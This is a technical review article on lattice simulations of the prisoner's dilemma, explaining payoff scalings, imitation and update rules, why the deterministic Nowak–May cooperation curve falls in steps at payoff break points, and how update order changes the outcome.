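# The collapse of cooperation as temptation rises in lattice simulations of the prisoner's dilemma

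## The prisoner's dilemma on a lattice and the cooperation curve

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or to defect. Two cooperators earn more than two defectors, yet each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Evolutionary game theory, which took shape in biology in the 1970s, models a population in which strategies that earn more become more common over time through reproduction or imitation, without assuming that players reason about their choices. In a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, cooperators die out. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players on a grid, let each one play only with nearby sites, and found that cooperators could survive in clusters.

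As the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises, the share of cooperators on the lattice shrinks, and in many simulations it reaches zero within a narrow range of rewards. A plot of that share against the reward is called the cooperation curve. Physicists became interested in the curve because the disappearance of cooperators resembles a phase transition, a change of state such as water freezing or heated iron losing its magnetism. Phase transitions can be abrupt or gradual, and it is hard to tell from a plotted curve which kind it shows.

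### Payoffs and scalings

The game has four payoffs, but researchers usually fix three of them, or link the payoffs to one another, so that a single number measures the temptation to defect. Most lattice studies do this in one of two ways.

| A player who... | Symbol | Weak scaling | Cost scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects against a cooperator | T (temptation) | b | 1 + r |
| cooperates with a cooperator | R (reward) | 1 | 1 |
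| defects against a defector | P (punishment) | 0 | 0 |
| cooperates with a defector | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 | −r |

*Games on Grids* (Nowak and Sigmund 1999) defines the prisoner's dilemma as a game in which T > R > P > S. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. In the weak scaling that Nowak and May introduced, this condition keeps b below 2.

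The weak scaling breaks the prisoner's dilemma ranking in one place, by setting P equal to S. A player who meets a defector earns nothing either way, so defection is no longer strictly better against a defector. If S rises even slightly above P, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and the game becomes the snowdrift game (also called Chicken or Hawk–Dove). The weak form is therefore on the border between the two games. Szabó and Fáth (2007) note in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs* that Nowak and May got the same qualitative behaviour with S slightly below zero. This is the usual defence of the simplification, but it does not show that the threshold, the temptation above which cooperators always die out on a very large lattice, is independent of S.

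The cost scaling starts from a more concrete story. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit B, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Mutual cooperation then earns each player B − c, a lone defector earns B, and the cooperator it exploits earns −c. Dividing everything by B − c gives the last column of the table, with r = c/(B − c), the cost divided by the net benefit. (Papers that use this scaling often write a small b for the benefit, which has nothing to do with the temptation b.)

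The parameters r and b − 1 are not interchangeable, although both equal T − R. Raising b only increases the gain from exploiting a cooperator, while raising r also increases the loss from being exploited. Richter (2019), in *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games*, distinguishes these two effects as "gamble-intending" and "risk-averting" dilemma strength.

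Cooperators can survive in the weak scaling at a temptation that eliminates them in the cost scaling. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, simulated the cost scaling on a four-neighbour square lattice with noisy imitation (defined below) at noise 0.1, and found that cooperators die out above r = 0.02112, where T is about 1.021. For the weak scaling, on the same kind of lattice and with the same rule, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators survive at T = 1.03 for every noise level between about 0.084 and 1.15.

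Papers also differ in which ratio they call r. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026) defines r as c/B, cost over gross benefit, which always lies between 0 and 1. Cost over net benefit has no upper limit. The two ratios are close when costs are small (0.0207 and 0.0211 at Hauert and Szabó's threshold) but diverge quickly as costs rise. When the cost is half the gross benefit, c/B is 0.5 and cost over net benefit is 1. From here on, "temptation" means b in the weak scaling unless stated otherwise.

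### The lattice

Each site of an L × L square grid holds one player with one of two fixed strategies, always cooperate or always defect. Players have no memory and cannot treat one neighbour differently from another. In every round, each player plays one game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs.

Some studies give each player four neighbours (north, south, east and west), while others add the diagonals to make eight. With eight, a player's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, which never happens with four. Nearly all studies wrap the edges, joining the right-hand column to the left-hand one and the top row to the bottom one, so that every player has the same number of neighbours.

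Models also differ in whether they include self-interaction, in which each player also plays one game against itself. This adds 1 to every cooperator's total and 0 to every defector's. With four neighbours, a cooperator among cooperators then earns 5, while a defector in the same position earns 4b. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, included self-interaction at noise 0.1 and found that cooperators survived up to b = 1.8472. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, mapped the threshold without self-interaction across noise levels and found that it stayed below 1.1 throughout. Thresholds from papers that differ in this convention are not comparable.

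### Two rules for copying a neighbour

Nowak and May used a rule called unconditional imitation. Each player compares its total payoff with those of all its neighbours and copies the strategy of whoever earned most, keeping its own if no neighbour did better. The rule involves no chance, and in the original version all players update at the same time (synchronous updating), so the starting pattern determines everything that follows. A player's next strategy depends on its neighbours' totals, which in turn depend on their neighbours' strategies, so with eight neighbours it depends on a block of 5 × 5 sites.

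Noisy pairwise imitation brings in chance at two points. The simulation picks a player x at random and then one of its neighbours, y, also at random. Player x copies y's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_x − P_y)/K]),

where P_x and P_y are the two players' total payoffs and K is the noise. If the totals are equal, W is one half. If y earns much more than x, W is close to 1, and if y earns much less, it is close to 0 without ever reaching it. As K shrinks towards zero, x always copies a better-earning y and never a worse-earning one. As K grows without limit, payoffs stop mattering and the choice becomes a coin toss. Some papers write the same formula with β = 1/K and call β the intensity of selection.

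On a four-neighbour lattice without self-interaction, with b = 1.02 and K = 0.1, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 × 1.02 = 2.04. Suppose one of those neighbours has three cooperating neighbours of its own, so it earns 3. If the defector is x and this cooperator is y, the exponent is (2.04 − 3)/0.1 = −9.6, and the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.99993. With the roles swapped, the cooperator copies the lower-earning defector about once in 15,000 tries. At K = 0.4 it does so about once in 12.

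If the defector instead has three cooperating neighbours, at b = 1.02 it earns 3.06 against the cooperator's 3. The defector then copies the cooperator with probability 0.35, and the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.65. When b rises to 1.10, these probabilities become 0.05 and 0.95, but a defector with only two cooperating neighbours still copies the cooperator almost every time. A small rise in temptation therefore mainly affects contests between players with equal numbers of cooperating neighbours, which is much of the reason that changes of a few hundredths in b can matter so much under this rule.

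Under unconditional imitation, the first of these defectors instead checks all four neighbours. It becomes a cooperator unless one of its defecting neighbours has three cooperating neighbours, because such a defector earns 3.06, more than the cooperator's 3.

Pairwise imitation does not become unconditional imitation when the noise goes to zero. If the cooperator earning 3 beside the defector earning 3.06 also has a cooperating neighbour earning 4, it stays a cooperator under unconditional imitation. Under pairwise imitation with vanishing noise, it has a one-in-four chance of being matched with the defector, in which case it defects.

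Simulations with noisy imitation normally use asynchronous updating, in which one randomly chosen player revises its strategy at a time and the next revision starts from the changed lattice. The unit of time is the Monte Carlo step, which *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) defines for an L × L lattice as L² revisions. Each player gets one chance to revise per step on average, but about 37 per cent of players get none in any given step. The update order can be chosen separately from the copying rule, and researchers have also run unconditional imitation asynchronously.

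### From many runs to one curve

Each point on a cooperation curve comes from a separate experiment at one value of b. The program fills the lattice at random, usually with half cooperators and half defectors, and runs the rule until the share of cooperators, the cooperator density, stops drifting. It discards this initial period and averages the density over a further stretch. It often repeats the whole process with new random starts before plotting the point.

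Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describe a typical setup of 10,000 players and 10,000 time steps, with results averaged over the last 1,000 steps and over 100 repetitions. As they approached the threshold, Hauert and Szabó had to enlarge the lattice from 400 × 400 to 1,000 × 1,000 sites and lengthen the averaging period from 10,000 to a million steps. By contrast, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025), which uses the weak scaling with both copying rules, stops every simulation after 50 generations. That may be enough to compare policies far from the threshold, but it is too short to locate the threshold itself.

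The random start can matter as well. Cooperators do best in compact blocks, and in a half-and-half random start a given 3 × 3 block is all cooperators with probability 1/512. A 100 × 100 lattice will contain about 20 such blocks, while a 10 × 10 lattice will probably contain none. Perc and colleagues point out more generally in *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) that a random start needs a very large lattice, so that every viable local arrangement has a chance to form somewhere. The long-run density of cooperators on a large lattice often depends on the start under unconditional imitation, but Szabó and colleagues found that it does not under noisy imitation.

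Some runs reach an absorbing state, which the rules can never leave. If players change strategy only by imitation, cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has switched, because there is no cooperator left to copy. All-defect is therefore absorbing, and so is all-cooperate. The 2025 model that supplies the definition of the Monte Carlo step also lets players occasionally switch at random, and with such mutations neither uniform state is absorbing.

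On a finite lattice, noisy imitation always ends with all cooperators or all defectors, because some sequence of copying events, however unlikely, leads from any mixture to one of these states. The steady coexistence of cooperators and defectors in a published curve is therefore, strictly speaking, temporary. On a large lattice with temptation well below the threshold where cooperation collapses, it lasts longer than any practical simulation.

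### What a drop to zero can mean

If a plotted curve shows 20 per cent cooperators at one value of b and none at the next, the transition may be discontinuous. On an infinitely large lattice, the density of cooperators would then stay above some positive level up to the threshold, b_c, and drop straight to zero there. Typically, there is also a range of payoffs in which either of two outcomes can last, depending on the starting mixture. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, analyse a well-mixed example that combines two-player and three-player games. Its cooperative state first appears at a density of one half, and a population reaches it only if it starts with enough cooperators.

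The transition may instead be continuous, with the density falling to zero without a jump. Near the threshold b_c, the density often follows a power law, ρ ∝ (b_c − b)^β, where ρ is the cooperator density and β is now an exponent, unrelated to the selection intensity above. If β is less than 1, the curve becomes vertical where it meets the axis. With β = 0.5 and a proportionality constant of 1, the density is still 0.10 when b is 0.01 below the threshold, and 0.01 when b is 0.0001 below it. A continuous transition will therefore look like a jump in a simulation that raises b in steps of 0.01.

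The choice of axis can also hide how cooperation declines. Szabó and Fáth report that, with four neighbours and K = 0.4, the lattice goes from all cooperators to none as the temptation b rises by about 0.12. A plot from b = 1 to b = 2 in steps of 0.1 would show cooperators only at its first point.

A small lattice can also make the threshold look too low, and a short run can make it look too high. Just below the threshold, cooperators survive in a few scattered colonies that drift, split and vanish. On a small lattice, all of them can vanish by chance, so the plot shows zero where a larger lattice would have kept some cooperators. Just above the threshold, extinction is certain but slow, so a short run can end while cooperators remain and record a density that would later have fallen to zero. Long runs on large lattices reduce both errors but take a lot of computing time. Szabó and Fáth write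 that, in typical simulations of the time, measuring a density near 0.01 accurately could take several weeks on a personal computer.

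## Deterministic simulations: cooperation falls in steps

The rule in Nowak and May's 1992 and 1993 papers involves no chance after the random start, so it is the easiest case for seeing why cooperation falls where it does. Each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, and then all players apply unconditional imitation at the same moment. Nowak and Sigmund report that cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely over a wide range of temptations and from most starting patterns. Some of the resulting patterns are static, while others keep changing. For b between 1.8 and 2.0 they keep changing, but the share of cooperators is about 32 per cent whatever the starting pattern.

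Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, ran the model again on a 999 × 999 lattice and plotted the cooperator density over the last 50 time steps against b. The curve has 14 levels with abrupt changes between them. Beyond b = 2, defectors take over completely.

Under this rule, cooperators and defectors can coexist permanently even on a small lattice, which they cannot do under noisy imitation. A finite lattice has a finite number of possible patterns, and each pattern has exactly one successor, so every run must end in a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle, and either can contain both strategies. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) notes that reaching the cycle can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

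### Why the curve has steps

Cooperation falls in steps because players look for the best earner, and raising b changes which player that is only at certain values. Without self-interaction, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a defector with m cooperating neighbours earns m × b. Raising b cannot change the ranking of two cooperators, whose earnings don't depend on b, or of two defectors, because the one with more cooperating neighbours earns more at any b. It can change the ranking of a cooperator and a defector, but only where m × b = n, that is, where b equals n/m, a ratio of two small whole numbers.

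With eight neighbours and no self-interaction, there are ten such break points between 1 and 2: 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4. Self-interaction lets a cooperator earn 9, which adds 9/8, 9/7 and 9/5. Nowak's 2006 list also includes 9/5, although no cooperator in the game he sets out there can earn 9. The resulting thirteen break points divide the range from 1 to 2 into 14 intervals, and values above 2 form a fifteenth. Alfaro and Sanjuán saw only 14 levels because the density did not change between 7/6 and 6/5, for reasons they could not identify.

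Two values of b inside the same interval therefore give the same pattern at every time step if both runs start from the same pattern. The density is exactly constant between break points, and any change at a break point is a jump. This holds on a lattice of any size. Players follow different update rules on the two sides of a break point, in the sense that the same neighbourhood can lead to a different choice. The density need not change smoothly from one rule to the next, so a jump does not require a collective effect like the one that makes water freeze.

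When b falls exactly on a break point, ties occur and the lattice follows a different rule from those on either side. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) reports this for the four-neighbour lattice with general payoffs. The density of cooperators is constant between the lines in the payoff plane where a cooperator and a defector tie, usually jumps when the payoffs cross such a line, and can take a very different value on the line itself. This matters for reading published curves because the round values people often simulate (1.2, 1.25, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.75) are all break points of the eight-neighbour game.

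The effect of a break point depends on how often the tied neighbourhoods occur. Nowak's simulations without self-interaction, on a 100 × 100 lattice, show some of the smaller changes. At b = 1.10 most players cooperate, and thin, stationary lines of defectors run through the lattice. At b = 1.15 the lines begin to flicker at their ends. A defector at the end of a line one site wide has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7b, which exceeds the 8 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators once b passes 8/7, or about 1.143.

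At b = 1.35 the whole network pulsates, with lines alternating between one and three sites wide. A defector inside a thin line has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6b, which exceeds 8 once b passes 4/3, so the cooperators on both sides defect. The line is then three sites wide, and its outer defectors have only three cooperating neighbours each. They earn 3b, less than the 5 of the cooperators next to them, and switch back. Cooperators keep their majority throughout this cycle and lose it only when b exceeds 8/5.

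### Why both sides can grow at once

Nowak and May's model is chaotic when the temptation is between 9/5 and 2. In this range, cooperators advance along straight boundaries while defectors advance at corners. Both limits follow from the payoffs, which include self-interaction.

Suppose cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half. A cooperator on the boundary has five cooperating neighbours and earns 6, counting its game with itself. A defector on the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. Defectors on the boundary compare these totals and switch to cooperation when 6 > 3b, so the cooperators' front advances one site per step as long as b < 2.

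When a large square of defectors sits among cooperators, the defector at each corner has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. The cooperators touching that corner also have neighbours further out that are surrounded by cooperators and earn 9. The cooperators at the corner therefore switch to defection only when 5b > 9, or b > 9/5. Between 9/5 and 2, the square grows at its corners and shrinks along its sides. Its outline becomes irregular, with new corners and straight stretches where the process repeats. Without self-interaction, the same two comparisons are 5 > 3b and 5b > 8, and the range narrows to between 8/5 and 5/3. Nowak puts the share of cooperators in this range at roughly 30 per cent from most starting patterns.

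| Event (eight neighbours) | Without self-interaction | With self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows | b < 3/2 | b < 2 |
| A straight front of cooperators advances | b < 5/3 | b < 2 |
| A large block of defectors grows at its corners | b > 8/5 | b > 9/5 |
| Both fronts and corners grow | 8/5 to 5/3 | 9/5 to 2 |
| A 3 × 3 block of cooperators survives without growing | 5/3 to 8/3 | 2 to 3 |

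Nowak and Sigmund write the front condition for arbitrary payoffs, without self-interaction, as 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) likewise places the limit of the cooperators' advance under unconditional imitation where payoffs are equal across a flat boundary. In the cost scaling, where S = −r and T = 1 + r, the condition becomes 5 − 3r > 3 + 3r, or r < 1/3. The front then stops at a temptation of 4/3, instead of 5/3 in the weak scaling, because each boundary cooperator also loses r to each of its three defecting neighbours.

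Alfaro and Sanjuán tested for chaos by letting the model settle, copying it with one player's strategy reversed, and running both versions. They counted the sites where the two lattices differed and divided by the number expected for two unrelated random patterns with the same density of cooperators. This ratio stayed at or near zero for most values of b but climbed to nearly 1 between 1.8 and 2, where one changed player eventually made the two lattices as different as two patterns chosen independently. The characteristic time for this was about 0.56 L steps on an L × L lattice, close to the fastest possible, since a player can affect sites at most two steps away per round. The share of cooperators stayed the same in both copies. A cooperation curve shows only this share, which remains predictable in the chaotic window, so it doesn't reveal that the pattern is unpredictable.

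Alfaro and Sanjuán also dispute Nowak and May's description of some of these patterns as fractal. On the 999 × 999 lattice, the clusters were all about the same size, with no smaller copies inside larger ones. This disagreement doesn't affect the density, and it may be smaller than it sounds, because Alfaro and Sanjuán's pictures show the lattice after it has settled, while Nowak's description concerns a pattern still growing from a single defector.

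### A 3 × 3 block of cooperators

Above the window cooperators no longer advance, but some of them survive. The smallest arrangement that can do so is a 3 × 3 block. Without self-interaction, in a sea of defectors, its members earn the following:

- the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8
- each of the four players in the middle of a side has five and earns 5
- each of the four corner players has three and earns 3.

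The defectors that earn the most are the four outside the block that face the middle of a side. Each touches three cooperators and earns 3b. Defectors directly beside a corner player touch two and earn 2b, and those diagonally off a corner of the block touch one and earn b.

If b is below 5/3, a side player's payoff of 5 exceeds 3b. The three defectors along each side all touch that side player and switch, so the block spreads on all four sides. The defectors diagonally off the corners have a cooperating neighbour earning 3 and defecting neighbours earning 2b, so they switch only if b < 3/2. After one step, the cooperators form a full 5 × 5 square if b is below 3/2, and a 5 × 5 square without its corners (21 players) if b is between 3/2 and 5/3. The block continues to grow in both cases.

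Between 5/3 and 8/3 no player switches, so the block stays the same size. The four defectors facing the middle of a side earn 3b, which is now more than a side player's 5. The defectors facing a corner player along a side each touch one of these four, so they keep defecting. Those diagonally off a corner touch defectors earning 2b, which is more than the corner player's 3. The eight outer cooperators each touch a defector who earns more than they do, but they copy the centre, which earns 8. Above 8/3 the defectors' 3b exceeds the centre's 8, so all eight outer cooperators defect at once, and the centre, left alone, defects in the next step.

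Smaller or thinner groups fail above 5/3 because they have no centre player surrounded by cooperators. In a block two sites wide, however long, cooperators have at most five cooperating neighbours and so earn at most 5, while the defectors outside earn 3b. A rectangle must be at least three sites wide in both directions to contain a player who earns 8.

### A census of surviving clusters

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, counted which clusters account for cooperation along the whole curve. The simulations used eight neighbours without self-interaction, a 100 × 100 lattice with wrapped edges, and a random start split evenly between cooperators and defectors. For each value of b, there were 1,000 runs of 100 time steps. A program then sorted the final clusters of cooperators by shape and by whether they had changed since the previous step.

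| b | Position among the break points | Cooperator density | Unchanging clusters per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | between 3/2 and 8/5 | 0.883 | 0.004 |
| 1.60 | exactly 8/5 | 0.430 | 0 |
| 1.65 and 1.66 | between 8/5 and 5/3 | 0.209 | 0 |
| 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 | between 5/3 and 7/4 | 0.00022 | 0.226 |
| 1.75 | exactly 7/4 | 0.000064 | 0.068 |
| 1.80 to 1.95 | between 7/4 and 2 | 0.000047 | 0.050 |
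| 2.00 | exactly 2 | 0.0000078 | 0.008 |

The break points suggest that the density of cooperators falls in two steps as b rises. It drops from 0.88 to 0.21 at b = 8/5, where defector corners start to grow, and from 0.21 to 0.0002 at b = 5/3, where cooperator fronts stop. The density of 0.43 makes the decline look continuous, but it belongs only to b = 8/5, where 5b and 8 tie, and a simulation at 1.59 or 1.61 should not reproduce it.

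At lower temptations the density stays between 0.82 and 0.95 but does not fall steadily. It is 0.88 at b = 1.15, 0.90 at 1.30 and 0.87 at 1.35. Some of this variation may come from recording only the last time step, since the lines of defectors are wide at some steps and narrow at others.

On 10,000 sites, the density of 0.00022 is an average of 2.2 cooperators per run. No run ended with just two or three cooperators, because the smallest surviving block has nine. There were 0.226 unchanging clusters per run, or about one surviving block in every four or five runs. Of these blocks, 77 per cent were 3 × 3 and 19 per cent were 3 × 4. If the blocks occurred independently, about four runs in five ended with no cooperators.

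Nearly all of the 20 or so all-cooperator 3 × 3 blocks in the starting pattern disappear. The calculation for an isolated block assumes that only defectors surround it, but a random start also places other cooperators nearby. A defector beside the block may touch some of these as well. If it has five cooperating neighbours in total, it earns 5b, which is more than the 8 earned by the block's central player whenever b is above 8/5, and the block loses a player. Most blocks meet such a defector in the first few steps, before the stray cooperators around them have died out.

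The same effect explains why the density keeps stepping down above b = 5/3, although an isolated block is equally safe at 1.70 and at 2.00. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4b, which reaches 7 at b = 7/4 and 8 at b = 2, the two values where the density drops further in the census.

Cooperators can survive past b = 5/3 on a very large lattice, so 5/3 is not strictly the threshold of this model. If a lattice of 100 × 100 sites yields 0.226 blocks of cooperators on average, one of 1,000 × 1,000 sites should yield about 23, and a run without survivors would be very unlikely. The density of cooperators would stay at about 0.0002 however large the lattice, and isolated blocks can last up to b = 8/3. That density is too low to see on a plotted curve, and for practical purposes cooperation ends at 5/3.

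Segovia-Martin ran the same game on random networks in which each player also has eight neighbours, but the neighbours are rarely neighbours of one another. Drops may occur at the same break points, which depend only on the number of neighbours, but their sizes are quite different because the neighbours are arranged differently. The density of cooperators falls from 0.92 to 0.64 between b = 1.10 and 1.15, across the break point at 8/7, and is down to 0.19 at b = 1.45, where the lattice still has 0.88. The cooperators that survive at high temptation are mostly in stars, each made up of one cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours.

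### Is the drop "kinetic rather than critical"?

Segovia-Martin describes the collapse near 5/3 as "kinetic rather than critical". In this account, rectangular blocks of cooperators can still grow as b approaches 5/3, but the other shapes, compact or irregular, that do most of the spreading below 1.6 become unstable or stop expanding. The number of successful seeds falls about a hundredfold, and the remaining blocks cannot fill the lattice in the time available.

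For temptations between 8/5 and 5/3, the census gives a mean cooperator density of 0.21, but the density varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the average run still contains about 65 changing clusters. Nowak reports a density of about 30 per cent for the same interval, almost constant in time on a large enough lattice. The census density is lower most likely because many of the runs had not finished. Most cooperators die in the first steps, and the lattice then refills from a few seeds. A cluster whose sides advance by one site per step needs about 50 steps to cover a 100 × 100 lattice, and defector corners slow it down. Some runs may also have started with no seed that could grow. Longer runs would separate these cases, but the census has only one run length and one lattice size. A later section covers methods for extrapolating from several sizes.

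The account works less well at b = 5/3. The density falls about a thousandfold between b = 1.66 and b = 1.67. According to the census's payoff table, a 3 × 3 block expands without limit below 5/3 if nothing interferes, and is frozen above it. This loss of the ability to grow is the main change at 5/3.

The argument for a gradual slowdown also rests on Segovia-Martin's growth velocity for a block's edge, defined as 5 − 3b, which shrinks from 0.2 at b = 1.60 to 0.05 at 1.65 and 0.02 at 1.66. This quantity is the payoff margin between a side cooperator and the best defector outside, and it does not measure speed. Under a deterministic rule a defector switches whenever the margin is positive, so the edge advances by one site per step at 1.66 just as it does at 1.61. The census results confirm this. If 5 − 3b were a speed, blocks would grow 2.5 times as fast at 1.65 as at 1.66, but the results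 for the two values are the same to the last printed digit, with a density of 0.209, a standard deviation of 0.140 and 64.600 changing clusters per run. The rows for 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70 also agree completely, as do those from 1.80 to 1.95. The match suggests that the program used the same 1,000 starting patterns for every b. A margin can act as a speed under noisy imitation, where the probability of copying depends on the size of the payoff difference.

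The census is correct that "critical" is not the right word for the drop either. Near a critical point, the density would change more and more steeply as b approached the threshold, but here it does not change until b reaches 5/3. The drop comes from a change in the rule. Slow growth affects how close a short run gets to the final density on the lower side of the drop.

### Dependence on the starting mix

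A cooperation curve for this model also depends on how many cooperators the run starts with. In Nowak's analysis without self-interaction, only clusters of cooperators can keep growing when b is below 8/5, and only clusters of defectors can when b is above 5/3. In both ranges the final density depends strongly on how the run starts. Between 8/5 and 5/3 both kinds of cluster can grow, and most starts lead to the same mixture. The lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* make the same comparison by plotting the final density against the starting density at b = 1.35 and b = 1.65.

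When the temptation is above 5/3, cooperators cannot regain the ground they lose in the first few steps, so the number of 3 × 3 blocks of cooperators in the starting pattern determines the outcome. With a starting share p of cooperators, a given block is complete with probability p⁹, which is 1 in 512 for p = 0.5, about 1 in 7 for p = 0.8, and about 1 in 2 million for p = 0.2. When the temptation is below 8/5, a few growing clusters are enough for cooperators to take most of the lattice, and the starting pattern determines where the clusters meet and how many lines of defectors stay trapped between them.

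Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, measured the effect on a four-neighbour lattice without self-interaction. Their players copied the best earner, as in Nowak and May's model, but revised one at a time in random order. This change can alter the outcome considerably, as the next section explains. They asked how large the starting share of cooperators must be for a giant cluster to form, meaning a connected group of cooperators comparable in size to the whole lattice. This is called a percolation problem, by analogy with a liquid finding a connected path through a porous material. They used lattices of up to 1,600 × 1,600 sites and 1,000 to 20,000 runs per setting.

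With four neighbours the break points up to 2 are 4/3, 3/2 and 2, and Yang and colleagues found one answer for each interval:

| Temptation | Starting share of cooperators needed for a giant cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 0.7551 |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 1 (a single defector prevents it) |
| 3/2 to 2 | 0.9553 |
| above 2 | 1 (a single defector prevents it) |

The second row is odd because cooperators have a harder time holding together at b = 1.4 than at b = 1.9. The payoffs around one isolated defector explain why. It earns 4b, and the first of its neighbours to revise copies it. Each of the two defectors then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. When b is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so the pair spreads no further.

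When b > 4/3, the pair keeps growing, usually as a winding line that lengthens at its tips. A defector in the middle of the line has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, while the cooperators beside it can earn 3. If b < 3/2, those cooperators take the site back. The line breaks into pieces with new tips, which grow again, so the disturbance spreads through the whole lattice. If 3/2 < b < 2, the line stays where it is. Its tips eventually reach places where they have only two cooperating neighbours, and they usually stop there because 2b is less than 4. Each starting defector then affects only a limited area, and a giant cluster survives if there are few enough starting defectors. When b > 2, even a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns more than any cooperator, so the spread doesn't stop.

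At the transition, the largest cluster also scales differently with lattice size across the intervals. Below 4/3, the exponents match those of ordinary site percolation, in which each site is filled or empty at random. Between 3/2 and 2, they are close to those of invasion percolation with trapping, a model of one fluid pushing another out of porous rock and leaving pockets behind. These exponents are consistent with the description of lines that grow until they get stuck, but they do not prove it.

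In the interval from 1 to 4/3, more than half of the players cooperate at the point where the giant cluster first appears. Below that point there can still be many cooperators in separate groups, so the absence of a giant cluster does not imply a low density of cooperators. The results do show that a deterministic model has a family of cooperation curves, one for each starting mix. A half-and-half start, the usual choice, is below all four thresholds in the table.

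### Chaotic regimes with four neighbours

Earlier work had located the chaotic interval of the four-neighbour game by counting payoffs. Nowak places it at temptations between 4/3 and 3/2, and *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* finds large domains of cooperators up to 1.33 and spatial chaos after that. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, extended the map to games in which S and P differ, with all players copying the best earner at the same moment. For each pair of payoffs, the study compared two nearly identical lattices, measuring how fast a very small difference between them grows in a single step and whether a difference remains in the long run.

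The two tests often give different results. In large parts of the payoff plane, small differences grow at first but later disappear as the lattice settles into stable domains. Lasting chaos occupies a smaller region, bordered by lines on which a particular cooperator and a particular defector earn the same. For the weak scaling, the borders are at b = 4/3, where a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns the same as a fully protected cooperator, and at b = 3/2, where a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns the same as a cooperator with three. The same two comparisons determine whether a line of defectors grows at its tips and whether it dissolves in the middle.

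Aydogmus repeated the comparison starting with 20, 50 and 80 per cent cooperators. The region where small differences grow in the first step changed greatly, because different starts contain different local arrangements, but the borders of the region of lasting chaos did not move. Clusters continually form and break up in the region of lasting chaos, so the lattice eventually contains the same kinds of arrangement whatever the starting mix. This gives a reason for Nowak's observation that the starting mix matters least where both sides keep growing.

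In the weak prisoner's dilemma with 20 per cent cooperators at the start and temptation between 4/3 and 3/2, very small disturbances shrink on average in the first step, but larger ones persist indefinitely. This differs from the usual picture of chaos, in which tiny disturbances grow. Aydogmus calls it subcritical chaos and compares it to a flow of water that stays smooth after small disturbances but becomes turbulent after a large one. The main maps come from lattices of 50 × 50 sites, and lattices of 100 × 100 and 200 × 200 gave indistinguishable maps. In the subcritical region, the larger disturbances were still there after 100,000 steps.

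## Simulations with random update order and noisy imitation

### The dispute over update order

The chaotic mixture that Nowak and May found at temptations between 9/5 and 2 depends on all players revising their strategies at the same moment. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance reran one of Nowak and May's experiments with different update timing. They filled a 99 × 99 lattice with cooperators and put a single defector at the centre. With synchronous updating they reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, and cooperators and defectors were still mixed after 217 generations. Then they let at most one player revise at a time, keeping the average number of revisions per generation the same. Each revising player still copied the highest earner in its neighbourhood, but within about a hundred generations every player was a defector.

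Huberman and Glance argued that natural social systems seldom have a global clock. Players act at different times, on information that may be out of date, so a simulation in which everyone moves together can produce patterns that don't occur in real systems. They also ran asynchronous simulations with delayed scores and found that more cooperators survived as the delay grew. This fits the synchronous result, because players who all move together also act on payoffs that the others' moves are about to change.

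Huberman and Glance did not state the value of b they used, but the pattern they reproduced occurs when b is between 1.8 and 2. They wrote, more generally, that a lattice with at least one defector at the start always ends in defection, and that this cast doubt on the idea that territory favours cooperation.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations across the full range of temptations from 1 to 2. As Nowak and Sigmund recount, they changed the update order and also added chance to the copying rule. A site goes to a cooperator with probability

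Σ A_i^m s_i / Σ A_i^m,

where the sums run over the site and its neighbours, A_i is the total payoff of player i, and s_i is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. At m = 0 payoffs do not matter. At m = 1 each player's chance of taking the site is proportional to its payoff, and as m grows without limit the rule becomes unconditional imitation. If a cooperator earning 6 competes with a defector earning 5.55, the cooperator's chance is 1.08 times as large at m = 1 and about 2,400 times as large at m = 100.

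Cooperators survived under both update orders over large parts of this range. At high temptations and very large m, they survived only with synchronous updating, as Huberman and Glance had found. At m = 1, they instead survived at more values of b with asynchronous updating, although the range was small under both update orders. Cooperators sometimes died out at m = 1 even though they earned more on average than defectors, because the high payoffs deep inside a cluster do not help the cooperators at its edge, where they compete with defectors.

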